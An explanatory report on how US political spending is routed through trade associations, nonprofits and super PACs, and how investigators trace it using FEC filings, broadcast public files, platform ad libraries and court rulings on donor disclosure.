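# Tracing Political Spending Routed Through Trade Associations and Nonprofits

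## How political money moves and what it means to trace it

Companies, unions and wealthy individuals in the United States can buy election advertising or lobby in their own names, or they can give money to another organization that does it for them. That organization is often a trade association, nonprofit or shell company, and most of these do not have to tell the public who funds them. "Dark money" is political spending by groups that do not disclose their funders. Most of it is legal, and Massoglia (2025) counted a record $1.9 billion of it in the 2024 federal elections. Tracing political money means starting from something visible, such as an advertisement, and working back through the organizations that handled the money.

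In a hypothetical chain, Company A pays $1 million in dues to B, a trade association exempt from tax under section 501(c)(6) of the Internal Revenue Code. B grants $600,000 to C, a "social welfare" nonprofit exempt under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby without limit and do some election work. C gives $500,000 to D, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it works independently of candidates. D buys television advertisements urging voters to defeat a senator. B and C are intermediaries because they receive money and pass it on toward political spending. Each keeps some of the money, so an investigator cannot trace it just by looking for the same sum at every step.

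### What a voter, a regulator and a journalist can see

A voter who watches the advertisement sees a notice that D paid for it and that no candidate authorized it. If D has a bland name, the voter learns very little from the notice.

Two federal agencies see more. D reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, and must identify everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. D's report therefore lists C and its $500,000. B and C file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organizations must make public. The IRS announced in July 2018 that it would stop collecting donors' names on these returns, though it can still ask for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018). A's name may therefore never reach either agency in a routine filing.

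A regulator can in principle demand records that the public never sees, but the FEC needs four votes to act. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported in October that the commission had only two members left and could not enforce the law. The seats were still empty in early November, after the midterms, when former Republican commissioners were pressing the Senate to confirm President Trump's nominees (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026).

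A journalist can compare the two sets of filings. D's report to the FEC identifies C, and B's public tax return shows a grant to C. Tracing the money back to B still requires an inference, because C may have had other income and the filings do not show that B's grant paid for C's gift. Usually no public filing links B to A. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, a tax-exempt organization generally need not reveal its contributors. To identify A, the journalist needs a leak, a court record or a voluntary statement by A.

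### Four answers to the question of who paid

A trace of D's advertisement can produce four different names, all correct. The payer of record, the organization named in the disclaimer or filing, is D. The immediate funder is C, which gave D the money. The original source is A, whose own income ultimately paid for the advertisement. The decision-maker is whoever in the chain chose to spend the money on this senator. Reports about political money often confuse these roles, for instance by treating a super PAC's largest listed donor as the origin of its funds.

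Even the original source is sometimes ambiguous, because members of an association pool their money. Suppose B collected $10 million in dues that year, $1 million of it from A, and C's whole gift to D came out of B's grant. If we count proportionally, A paid for $50,000 of D's advertising. If A instead paid its $1 million as a special assessment for this campaign, A paid for all $500,000. The bank transfers could look identical in both cases, so only evidence of what A and B agreed would distinguish them.

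It is even harder to establish who decided to spend the money. A's chief executive may have asked B for the campaign, or B's board may have planned it without consulting A, and a consultant at D may have picked the senator. The largest donor may not be the person who directs the spending. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) describes a small political association whose president, David Keating, chose which candidates to support or oppose and where to advertise. Keating planned to give it $5,500, while Fred Young, who had no other tie to the group, planned to give $110,000. A list of donors would put Young at the top but would not show who chose the candidates.

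If AI systems make an organization's decisions, a trace could correctly identify every payer and funder without finding a person who chose the candidate, the amount or the message. A list of donors would then show whose money was spent, but not who decided how to spend it.

Political money can be traced through a long chain of groups if each one must disclose its donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, reported raising $50.3 million, including $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026). It then gave $5 million to another super PAC, Think Big. Both committees must disclose their donors, so anyone who sees Leading the Future among Think Big's donors can find those four names in Leading the Future's own report. Leading the Future also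 gave $5 million to Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The public can trace that gift because Leading the Future reported it, but cannot see who else funds the nonprofit.

A trace breaks at a group that does not disclose its donors. Jain and Wood (2024), in *Facebook Political Ads and Accountability*, use the term "gray money" for the common case in which such a group gives to one that does disclose. The second group's report is complete, but the trail ends at the first group's name. C's gift to D is gray money in this sense.

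### Which bodies must name their donors

The duty to disclose depends mainly on the legal form of the organization, and only partly on what it does with the money.

| Body | Must it publicly name donors? | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Yes, above $200 | Contribution limits apply |
| Traditional PACs (committees that may give to candidates) | Yes, above $200 | An individual may give at most $5,000 a year |
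| Super PACs | Yes, above $200 | No limit on gifts; the listed donor may be a nonprofit or a company |
| 501(c)(3) organizations (charities) | Generally no | Private foundations must name contributors |
| 501(c)(4) organizations (social welfare groups) | Generally no | Must name some donors if they buy certain election ads themselves |
| 501(c)(6) organizations (trade associations) | Generally no | Same as for 501(c)(4) organizations |
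| Companies | Generally no | Same rule for certain election ads; most of their money comes from customers and investors, not donors |

The qualification about election ads has a contested history. It concerns independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat, made without coordinating with a candidate or party. In 2012 Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) group, reported spending more than $6 million this way in Ohio's Senate race and named no donors. An FEC regulation allowed this because it required a group to name only those who had given to further the particular expenditure it was reporting, and donors rarely earmark money so narrowly.

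The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington sued, and in August 2018 a federal district court struck the regulation down. Under guidance the FEC (2018) then issued, a nonprofit or company that spends more than $250 on independent expenditures in an election must name everyone who gave it more than $200 in the year for political purposes. This requirement is much broader than the old rule, but donors who gave for a group's general work still need not be named.

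The rule is also easy to avoid. The Congressional Research Service pointed out at the time that a group could stop making independent expenditures and give to a super PAC instead. C does this and buys no advertisements, so the rule never applies to it. According to Massoglia, large transfers to allied super PACs have largely displaced direct advertising by such groups since at least 2020. If C had bought the advertisements itself with a grant that B had earmarked for politics, its report would have named B but not A.

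### Express advocacy, issue ads and the broadcast windows

For groups that do buy their own advertising, whether they must report anything can depend on a few words. To keep campaign finance rules from being too vague to enforce, the Supreme Court in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) defined express advocacy by words such as "vote for", "elect", "support", "vote against", "defeat" and "reject". An ad that ends "Defeat Senator Smith" is express advocacy. One that ends "Senator Smith voted to raise your electric bill. Call and complain" is an issue ad because it attacks a politician without asking for a vote, though most viewers in an election year would take the same message from both.

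The distinction matters much more for C than for D. If C runs only issue ads, it generally has nothing to file with the FEC. D is a super PAC, which is a political committee and must report its spending and donors whatever its advertisements say.

Congress closed part of this gap in 2002 by regulating certain ads, called electioneering communications, according to their timing. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* sets out the test. The ad must run on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio and refer to a clearly identified federal candidate. It must also appear within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the district or state where the candidate is running. The sponsor's intent is irrelevant. In 2026 the general election window opened on September 4, and the law firm Wiley warned clients in *Countdown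 to the 2026 Midterm Election* (2026) that even the words "your Congresswoman" in a television ad might be enough to trigger the rule.

So if C had run its cable ad complaining about the electric bill on September 3, in a state whose primary was long past, it would not have had to report the ad to the FEC. The same ad run on September 4 would have counted toward the reporting threshold. A sponsor must report to the FEC within 24 hours once it spends more than $10,000 on such ads in a calendar year.

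This reporting requirement has two large gaps. The windows do not cover the internet, so C could run the ad on a video site on the eve of the election without filing this report. The report also lists only people who gave for the purpose of supporting such ads, a limit similar to the one the district court rejected for independent expenditures. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Van Hollen v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this limit, allowing social welfare groups and business associations to spend millions on these ads without disclosing donors. A report can therefore show that C paid for an ad without listing any contributors.

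### What the courts allowed in 2010, and what they assumed

Until 2010, federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for independent expenditures or electioneering communications. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer its film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, through cable on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. In *Citizens United* (2010), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban. It reasoned that the government may restrict political spending to prevent corruption, but that spending arranged without a candidate's involvement does not corrupt. The FEC notes in its summary of the case that corporations still could not contribute to candidates.

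Two months later, the D.C. Circuit extended this reasoning in SpeechNow. Keating's group planned to make only independent expenditures, but Young's $110,000 was far above the $5,000 a year that an individual could give to a political committee. The court held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, then contributions that fund it cannot corrupt either, so the government had no interest that justified limiting the donors' speech. This ruling led to super PACs. It can still be challenged elsewhere. Maine has capped contributions to super PACs, and a federal appeals court in Boston heard arguments over the cap in July 2026, as Miller (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*.

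Neither court loosened the disclosure rules. The D.C. Circuit required SpeechNow to register and report its donors, reasoning that voters have an interest in knowing who is behind a message about a candidate and who paid for it. SpeechNow intended to take money only from individuals, so voters could learn this from its donor list. Super PACs can now also take money from nonprofits and companies, and voters may not be able to tell from those names who supplied the money.

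The Supreme Court went further in defending disclosure, rejecting Citizens United's argument that Congress could require it only for express advocacy or its equivalent. The Court left an exception for groups that can show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals against their donors. Citizens United could not show this because it had disclosed donors for years and reported no such incident. The majority also expected the internet to make disclosure fast enough for shareholders to check whether a company's political spending served its interest in profits, and for citizens to see whose money supported elected officials.

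Massoglia, writing for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for fuller disclosure, says the decision rested significantly on an assumption that the new spending would be transparent. This slightly overstates the assumption's role. The majority struck down the ban on grounds of free speech and corruption. It clearly expressed confidence in disclosure, but mostly in a later part of the opinion, where it upheld the reporting rules. Those rules did not justify its confidence. They required a spender to identify itself and "certain contributors", but did not generally require those contributors to identify their own funders. A shareholder of company A who read every report D filed would find C's name and the sum of $500,000, but no mention of A.

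## Finding who paid for a political advertisement

Suppose D shows its ad against the senator on local television and runs shorter versions on Facebook and a streaming service. D is a super PAC and must put its name on all three, so the payer of record should be easy to find. How much else an investigator can learn depends on where the ad ran. Television stations must keep public files on the people who buy political time. The largest online platforms publish archives of political ads, called ad libraries, mostly under their own policies. Federal law does not require a streaming service to keep a public file or publish an ad library.

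### The disclaimer

Any public advertising by a political committee such as D must carry a disclaimer. Other sponsors need one if their ad expressly urges a vote for or against a federal candidate, asks for contributions or is an electioneering communication. If no candidate authorized the ad, the disclaimer must say so and give the payer's full name with a street address, telephone number or web address, according to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022).

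The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, requires the notice in television ads about candidates to stay up for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the height of the screen, according to the FCC's *Supporting Statement OMB 3060-0174 Revision* (2025).

The FEC took much longer to settle the rules for the internet. It excluded nearly all online ads in 2002, brought some back in 2006 after losing in court, and began work on a fuller rule in 2011. That rule, described in the FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022), took effect on March 1, 2023. It covers paid ads placed on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. Viewers must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking on anything. If the full disclaimer would fill more than 25 percent of the ad, the sponsor may shorten it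 to the sponsor's name or familiar acronym, with a link or pop-up that leads to the full text in one step.

Some very small or very brief digital ads may still carry no disclaimer. The law firm Wiley reported in *FEC Imposes New Disclaimer Requirements for Small Digital Ads* that three commissioners would continue to exempt some of these ads, which Wiley took to include five-second videos. The FEC needs four votes to act, so three members could block a case against such an ad.

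The larger omission is online issue ads. If C pays a video site to run its ad about the electric bill, FEC rules require no disclaimer, and any "paid for by" line comes from the platform's own policy.

### Broadcasters' public files

On television, C's issue ad would need a sponsor's name, because the FCC's own identification rules cover issue ads. Under those rules, when an agent buys time for someone else, the station must identify that other party if it could do so with reasonable diligence. But *Identifying TV Political and Issue Ad Sponsors in the Digital Age* (Scherer, 2020) explains that the statute requires a station to seek this information only from its own employees and the people it deals with directly. A station that sells time for D's ad deals with D or D's advertising agency and has no contact with C, B or A.

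The station must also record the purchase in its political file. The FCC's *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022) traces this duty to 1938. It now also applies to cable systems, satellite television and satellite radio, and since 2002 it has covered ads on any "political matter of national importance". Anyone can search the files on an FCC website. According to a guide for stations by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), the entry for an ad like D's should show the price, the dates and times, the candidate or issue, a contact person and the sponsor's chief executives or directors.

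Those officers' names are often the most useful part of the file. If D's treasurer also runs three other groups, the investigator can examine those groups next. A shared treasurer or agency is weak evidence of a connection by itself, though, because a few firms serve many committees.

The entries are often incomplete. Lerman Senter, another law firm that advises broadcasters, noted that agencies commonly give the station one officer's name or none. A station that has reason to think the list is incomplete must ask for more. The Campaign Legal Center's *Sponsorship Identification and the FCC's Online Political Files* examined 1,220 filings and found that only 788, or 65 percent, had fully completed forms. Stations need to keep the records for only two years, so they may already have discarded files from the 2024 election.

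### Streaming

The public file depends on an FCC-regulated company carrying the ad and on that company's staff handling the sale. Scherer pointed out that an ad on an internet-connected television may meet neither condition. A streaming service needs no FCC license, software often buys and places the ad without human contact, and two neighbors watching the same program may see different ads. In 2020, communications law did not require the sponsor of such an ad to identify itself to viewers.

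The FEC's 2022 rule has since narrowed this gap. When the commission first proposed widening the definition of public advertising, it cited smart televisions among other technologies, and the final wording covers ads on a "digital device". D's streaming ad therefore needs a disclaimer, but an issue ad from C does not. The streaming service does not have to keep a public file on either ad. D must still report its spending on the ad to the FEC, but C generally does not have to report an issue ad there, so a viewer who sees C's ad may have no way to look up who paid for it.

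### What the ad libraries recorded in 2018

Facebook, Google and Twitter opened their political ad libraries in the summer of 2018, after the controversy over propaganda in the 2016 election. For *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, Edelson, Dey and colleagues (2019) collected everything Google and Twitter had released by October 21, 2018, and about 75 percent of Facebook's archive. The collection contained more than 1.3 million ads from over 24,000 sponsors, who had spent more than $300 million. On Facebook, 82 percent of the ads cost less than $100 each. Ads that small may reach only a few hundred people, so without a library most outsiders would never know they had run.

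The three archives differed in what they covered and in how far a reader could trust the sponsor's name.

| | Facebook | Google | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads included | Candidates, elections and national issues | Federal candidates and officeholders only | Candidates and national issues |
| Sponsor | Text typed by the advertiser, unchecked | Name with a checked FEC or tax number | Name and some billing details; tax numbers checked from September 30, 2018 |
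| Spending and views | Ranges | Ranges | Exact figures |
| Targeting | None | Age, gender, location, some keywords | Age, gender, location |

The researchers tested Facebook's identity check by uploading an American identity card, and Facebook approved them about five minutes later. Facebook also mailed a postcard to confirm the advertiser's address, but it allowed 30 days for a reply and let ads run in the meantime. It did not check the "paid for by" line, so a Vice reporter was able to get approval for ads that appeared to come from U.S. senators.

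### Why a verified page can still be a front group

Better checks would have stopped the fake senators, but they are much less effective against a real organization that exists to hide who is paying. Google's method confirms that a sponsor is registered under the name it gives, and a shell company formed last month can pass that test without lying.

Edelson and colleagues found several sponsors of this kind. The company News for Democracy ran left-leaning ads on 14 Facebook pages, most of them designed to appeal to conservatives, including one named "The Holy Tribune". Journalists eventually linked it to MotiveAI, a liberal political advertising firm. "Citizens for Tobacco Rights" sponsored 355 ads. Its website and Facebook page disclosed that the cigarette company Philip Morris operated it, but the ads' disclaimers did not. Some oil and insurance lobbying groups used invented names on Facebook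 but gave Google their tax numbers and correct legal names. Looking up the same campaign in a second ad library can therefore reveal who is behind a made-up name in the first.

Once investigators have a reliable name, they can look for it in other records. Jain and Wood matched the "paid for by" lines on 430,044 Facebook ads that ran from August to November 2018 to filings with the FEC, the IRS and company registries, which let them sort 1,277 advertisers by how much of their funding they disclosed. They scored the wording of each ad with software that rates text from -1 (extremely negative) to +1 (extremely positive). Ads from dark money groups, which disclosed less than 5 percent of their contributions, averaged 0.06, while all other ads, including those from candidates and parties, averaged 0.31. Nearly 40 percent of the dark money ads had a negative score.

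The raw gap is large, but the evidence that hidden donors explain it is weaker. Candidates' ads are much more positive than outside groups' ads, and candidates must disclose their donors, so some of the gap reflects who was advertising. Jain and Wood's estimate for dark money alone has a p-value of 0.093, which they call significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is much stronger (p = 0.002) for groups that both hid their donors and registered with the FEC for only one election. The study also classed groups funded by gray money as disclosed, so D would count as transparent.

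The matching worked because Jain and Wood confined it to advertisers registered with the FEC. Registered advertisers placed 38 percent of the ads in Facebook's library but made up only 3 percent of its advertisers. Many of the rest were local groups or businesses with no reason to register, so an investigator who starts from one of their names will find no FEC report.

### How many political ads the libraries missed

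An ad library can include only the ads identified as political. Facebook relies mainly on advertisers to declare them, and uses software and user reports to find the others. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, tested how well this worked. From July 2020 to February 2021, they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages that had run at least one political ad, checking for new ads about once a day. They checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had marked it as political. To count the political ads Facebook had missed, they looked only at pages that plainly belonged to political actors, such as candidates and parties, because Facebook required those pages to declare every ad.

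Facebook missed 116,963 undeclared ads from these pages. It caught 72,678 undeclared ads across all pages, but many were not political. When the researchers examined a random sample of 300 caught ads from American advertisers, they judged 55 percent outside Facebook's own definition of a political ad and could not agree on another 23 percent. Applying the 55 percent figure worldwide, they estimated about 40,000 false detections. *Summary of findings*, from Cybersecurity for Democracy, the New York University center that took part in the study, puts the overall rate of wrong decisions at 83 percent.

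The library was more useful for American elections than that figure suggests, because the figure excludes the millions of ads that sponsors declared properly. In the United States, Facebook missed less than 1 percent of the ads from clearly political pages and 0.17 percent of those from organizations registered with the FEC. An investigator looking for D's ads would very probably have found them. The true number of missed ads is probably higher, because the researchers did not measure misses among pages that pose as local news sites or hobby groups, where front groups are more likely to hide.

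A political ad that Facebook misses also disappears from the library once it stops running. If Facebook catches the ad late, it keeps the ad in the library with a note that it ran without a disclaimer, but the public never learns who paid for it.

The audit also covered the months when Facebook suspended political advertising in the United States after the 2020 election. During the suspension, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ads. Le Pochat and colleagues inferred from the pages' history that these ads were very likely political. If so, the ban made them harder to trace without stopping them.

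### Changes since the audits

Some of the 2018 weaknesses have eased. By 2020 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, showed how it had verified an advertiser's identity, which some American sponsors had established with an FEC number, and kept political ads in its library for seven years. Google's library now also covers state candidates and ballot measures, but it generally leaves out issue ads that feature no politician, party or ballot measure. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, publishes yearly spreadsheets that list both the organization that placed an ad and the advertiser that paid for it, which helps when an agency bought the ad. Twitter banned political ads in late 2019 and, after becoming X, began accepting them again in the United States in 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its ad library in Europe omitted information such as which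 legal entity had paid for an ad.

The European Union has the most extensive rules on the label itself. Under its regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 10, 2025, an ad must identify its sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. A linked notice must state the amounts spent and whether the money came from public or private sources, and from inside or outside the EU. Ads from a front group such as "Citizens for Tobacco Rights" would therefore have to name the entity that controls it. The rules would reveal less in D's case, because C funds D without necessarily controlling it.

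In response to the new rules, Google announced in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025 that they would stop accepting political ads in the EU, arguing that the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. The two largest sellers of online ads therefore no longer carry declared political ads there, which leaves far fewer ads to carry the strict new label. Facebook's experience in 2020 suggests that some advertisers will keep running political ads there without declaring them. Both companies still sell political ads in the United States.

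### Paid influencers

In July 2022 the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi posted a video teasing Mehmet Oz, a Senate candidate in Pennsylvania, about moving there from New Jersey. The campaign of Oz's opponent, John Fetterman, had paid for the video, but nothing in it disclosed the payment. It spread widely and could easily have passed for a spontaneous joke.

The example comes from the Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025), which asks the FEC to close this gap. The commission's rules require a disclaimer when a committee pays a platform to show an ad. In January 2024, the commission specified that these rules do not apply when a committee pays a person to create or share a post. Most platforms have their own disclosure policies, but enforcement varies, as Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political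 social media influencers* (2023) noted.

Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris in 2024, reportedly spent $1 million on influencers. It expected to pay $5,000 to $15,000 per post and let the creators decide what to disclose about the payment.

Campaign finance reports rarely identify paid influencers, because committees usually pay an agency, which then pays the influencers. The Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly $4 million in payments to one agency, Village Marketing Agency, which does not appear to publish a list of the influencers it works with. An investigator can therefore see that the campaign bought posts, but not which ones.

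When the sponsor is a nonprofit, even the payment to the agency may not appear in the public record. The petition cites a 2025 Wired report that Chorus, a liberal nonprofit, offered Democratic influencers $8,000 a month under contracts that barred them from disclosing the arrangement. The FEC cannot adopt the requested rule until it again has at least four members.

### What the search finds about D

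D's television ad is much easier to trace than any of this. The disclaimer gives D's name and perhaps a web address. The station's file should list the price, the schedule, the agency that bought the time and one or more of D's officers. Facebook's library should contain the shorter version, with a range for what D spent on it and a breakdown of who saw it. C, B and A appear in none of these records, because D bought the ads and the sellers didn't have to ask where D got its money.

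## Following election spending through federal campaign reports

Anyone can find D's reports to the FEC by searching for its name on the commission's website. The list of independent expenditures shows what D spent, whom it paid and which candidate it supported or opposed. The itemized receipts show who gave D more than $200 in the year, with dates and amounts. Federal law requires D to identify each of these donors by name and address, and to add an occupation and employer only for individuals.

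The search therefore leads from D to C and gives the amount of the gift, $500,000, along with its date and C's street address. A search for C as a donor shows whether it has funded other committees, and a search for the address may turn up groups that share it. State business records show when C incorporated. If C has run programs for years, it may have paid D out of its general funds. If C incorporated a few weeks before the gift, somebody probably gave it the money for a particular purpose, though these records will not show who.

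### When the listed donor is a nonprofit

Future Forward was the main super PAC backing Joe Biden and then Kamala Harris in 2024. Its reports listed wealthy individuals by name, but one of its largest donors was Future Forward USA Action, an allied 501(c)(4) group. Readers could tell from the shared name that the two groups were connected, but they learned only that one part of Future Forward had paid another. This was gray money, so it could not be traced any further through FEC data.

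Unlike Future Forward USA Action, which was an established group, some nonprofits made very large gifts in the 2026 midterms within weeks of forming. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of November 11 about a cluster of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the campaign. At least $26 million of their money came from a single nonprofit formed only weeks earlier. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint against the nonprofit.

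A smaller case in Alaska shows how outsiders can spot a possible straw donor from dates alone. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), the group that sued over the Crossroads GPS case, made the allegation in *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme*, published on November 30, 2026. Ten days after incorporating, a nonprofit called Alaska Headwaters gave $1.4 million to Forward Alaska, a super PAC supporting Mary Peltola's Senate campaign. It gave another $777,915 in money and services over the next six weeks. By its own account, it formally launched 18 days after the first gift. CREW found no public activity apart from a website, which appeared to block search engines.

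CREW alleges that Alaska Headwaters was a straw donor, meaning that it gave someone else's money in its own name. Federal law forbids this and requires the recipient to report the true source of a gift that came through an intermediary. But a nonprofit does not break that law just by spending donations on politics. CREW would need to show that somebody gave Alaska Headwaters the money intending it to reach Forward Alaska. The timing makes this plausible, since a ten-day-old group has had little chance to raise $1.4 million for anything else. Still, a founding donor could have given the group a large sum and let its leaders decide how to use it, and the public filings would look the same. Bank records and messages between the two groups could settle this, but CREW has no power to demand them.

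CREW filed a similar complaint in 2018 about a company that gave $175,000 the day after it formed. In 2024, it filed another about Stop China Now, a nonprofit that gave a super PAC $1.6 million two weeks after forming.

Republican groups receive such gifts too, and the donor may already have some public record. *'Nonpolitical' Voter Registration Group Gave $1.5 Million to GOP Super PAC* (Moore, 2026) reported on Ready to Register, a group with ties to Elon Musk's America PAC. State election officials had warned about Ready to Register's misleading mailers before it made its first federal political contribution. An investigator who finds a group like this in a super PAC's receipts can use the mailers and the officials' warnings as leads, in addition to the group's name and address.

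### How the calendar hides donors until after the vote

A super PAC must report its late spending much sooner than it must report the donors who funded it. In the last weeks before an election, a group that spends $1,000 or more on independent expenditures must file a notice with the FEC within 24 hours. The notice shows the amount, the candidate and the company paid, but a super PAC's donors appear only in its regular reports.

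In 2026, the last regular report before the November 3 election was due on October 22 and covered activity through October 14. The next was due on December 3 and covered October 15 through November 23. If C had given D its $500,000 on October 14, D would have had to name C 12 days before the election. By waiting one day, C could have kept its name out of D's reports until a month after the election.

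Some groups appear to plan around this date. *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms* (Cook, 2026) describes Our Heritage Matters, a super PAC that registered on October 15, the first day of the new reporting period. By November 2 it had spent more than $8 million on 61 races in 18 states, and it did not have to name a donor until December 3.

The spending notices still revealed something about its aims. More than $4.4 million went to support 25 third-party candidates, and more than $3.5 million to oppose 35 Republicans. This suggests that whoever controlled the money wanted Republicans to lose, perhaps by drawing conservative voters to other candidates. Voters who saw the notices could have worked that out before the election, but they could not have identified the donors.

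On December 4, the New York Times examined campaign reports that had arrived the day before. According to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026), outside groups had delayed visible moves until after October 14 to avoid detection before the election. The new reports revealed many of those moves, but not all the donors who had funded them. Where the listed donor was a nonprofit, the reporting schedule meant that its name wasn't disclosed until December, and its legal status meant that its own funders remained undisclosed. An earlier deadline would have given voters only the nonprofit's name before the election.

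### What the law requires of nonprofits that buy ads

C itself could instead buy ads against the senator. It would then report the spending to the FEC on Form 5, which is for spenders that are not political committees. The dispute over Crossroads GPS was about whose names that form must include.

Two provisions of federal law, both dating from 1980, apply to a group that spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures:

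- 52 U.S.C. 30104(c)(1) requires it to report "all contributions received" from anyone who gave more than $200 in the year, with the date and amount. The law defines a contribution as money given "for the purpose of influencing any election for Federal office".
- 52 U.S.C. 30104(c)(2)(C) requires it to identify each person who gave more than $200 "for the purpose of furthering an independent expenditure".

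The FEC's regulation, also from 1980, omitted the duty in (c)(1). It restated (c)(2)(C) with one change, requiring filers to name only those who gave to further "the reported" independent expenditure.

A fundraiser in Tampa showed how much this change mattered. The D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2020) recounts that Karl Rove, an unpaid adviser to Crossroads, told guests about a donor willing to give $3 million to help elect Josh Mandel, the Republican Senate candidate in Ohio. The donor wanted others to match the gift, and the appeal raised $1.3 million. Crossroads then played 14 of its television ads and asked for more money.

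CREW argued that Crossroads should have named the $3 million donor and the guests who gave. The FEC's lawyers concluded that the regulation did not apply because the donor, who wanted Mandel to win, had not asked Crossroads to pay for any particular ad. The commissioners split 3 to 3 in November 2015 and dismissed the complaint the next month.

When the district court struck down the regulation in August 2018, it gave weight to the word "an" in (c)(2)(C), according to the case summary in FEC (2018). A donor who gives money for "an independent expenditure" does not need to know which one. The court also held that (c)(1) imposes a separate, broader duty that covers donors who want to influence federal elections in other ways. Later FEC guidance included money that a nonprofit passes on to candidates, parties or super PACs.

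Crossroads appealed, arguing that CREW's reading made (c)(2)(C) pointless because every donor that provision covers would already have to appear under (c)(1). The appeals court rejected this argument in August 2020. According to the FEC summary of the case, the court found that (c)(2)(C) still adds information because it shows which of the listed donors meant to pay for independent expenditures and which wanted only to support the group's other election work. Form 5 now marks this distinction with a note beside the donor's name.

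The ruling did not expose the donors at the Tampa fundraiser. When the complaint returned to the FEC in 2018, the agency's lawyers accepted that Crossroads had broken the law as the district court interpreted it, but recommended dismissal because the group had relied on the old regulation. The commissioners deadlocked again and closed the case. CREW did not challenge that decision in court.

If C gives D $500,000 and buys no ads of its own, it doesn't have to file Form 5. If it also spends $300 on an ad urging voters to defeat the senator, (c)(1) requires it to name everyone who gave it more than $200 for political purposes during that quarter. Because those purposes include gifts to super PACs, C would have to name the donors whose money went to D, and its lawyer would probably advise against buying the ad for that reason. B would also have to be named if it had made its grant for political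 purposes in that quarter.

Donor names also appear late on Form 5. The FEC's 2018 guidance confirmed that a nonprofit must name donors in its quarterly reports but not in its 24-hour and 48-hour notices, so the donors behind an ad that C ran in October might remain unknown until the end of January.

### The fight over what counts as a political gift

Even after the appeals court's ruling, it was unclear how many donors a nonprofit had to name. The court wrote that Crossroads would have to disclose "nearly all contributions" it received in any period when it made independent expenditures. But a contribution is legally a gift meant to influence an election, so this could cover far fewer people than all the group's donors. The guidance disappointed some campaigners for disclosure. Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner, acknowledged that the district court's opinion was narrower than people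 had first hoped (Slodysko, 2018).

The commissioners could not agree on a replacement for the old regulation. The FEC's *Reporting Independent Expenditures* (2022), an interim final rule issued in June, deleted the invalid text and added a note citing the two court decisions and stating that the statute remains in force. The note does not explain which gifts a nonprofit must report. The rule took effect on September 30, 2022.

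On the day the FEC approved the rule, its three Republican commissioners, Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and Trey Trainor, issued their own statement. According to the law firm Wiley's *FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits* (2022), they would require a nonprofit to name a donor only if the donor told it to use the money for express advocacy or gave in direct response to an appeal for express advocacy funds. They reasoned that the courts' phrase "political purposes" is ambiguous, and that reading it broadly could discourage speech that campaign finance law has no authority to regulate.

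Two Democratic commissioners took nearly the opposite position in a separate enforcement case. They concluded that a large issue group had to disclose nearly all the donations it received in a reporting period in which it made independent expenditures.

These readings differ when, for example, a donor sends C $50,000 with the instruction "Use this to help defeat Senator Smith" and C then buys its own ads urging people to vote against Smith.

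C would not have to name the donor under the old regulation, because the donor did not mention a particular ad. Under the courts' reading, C must list the donor with the date and amount, because (c)(1) covers any gift meant to influence a federal election. It is less clear whether C must also mark the gift as one for independent expenditures under (c)(2)(C), since the donor wanted Smith to lose but left the method to C.

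The three Republican commissioners would let C leave the donor out, because the instruction did not restrict the $50,000 to express advocacy. C could have spent it on canvassing or issue ads. C would have to name the donor if the money had come in response to an appeal to fund ads telling people to vote against Smith. Under the two Democrats' reading, C must name this donor and nearly all its other donors.

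Changing the donor's instruction changes some of the results. The table assumes that C had not asked for money for any particular purpose.

| Instruction with the $50,000 | Must C name the donor under the old regulation? | Under the courts' reading and 2018 guidance? | Under the 2022 Republican statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay for this ad against Smith" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Pay for ads urging votes against Smith" | No | Yes | Yes |
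| "Help defeat Smith" | No | Yes | No |
| None | No | Generally no | No |

The main dispute is over the third row. It matters because a donor who wants to stay anonymous can avoid mentioning ads.

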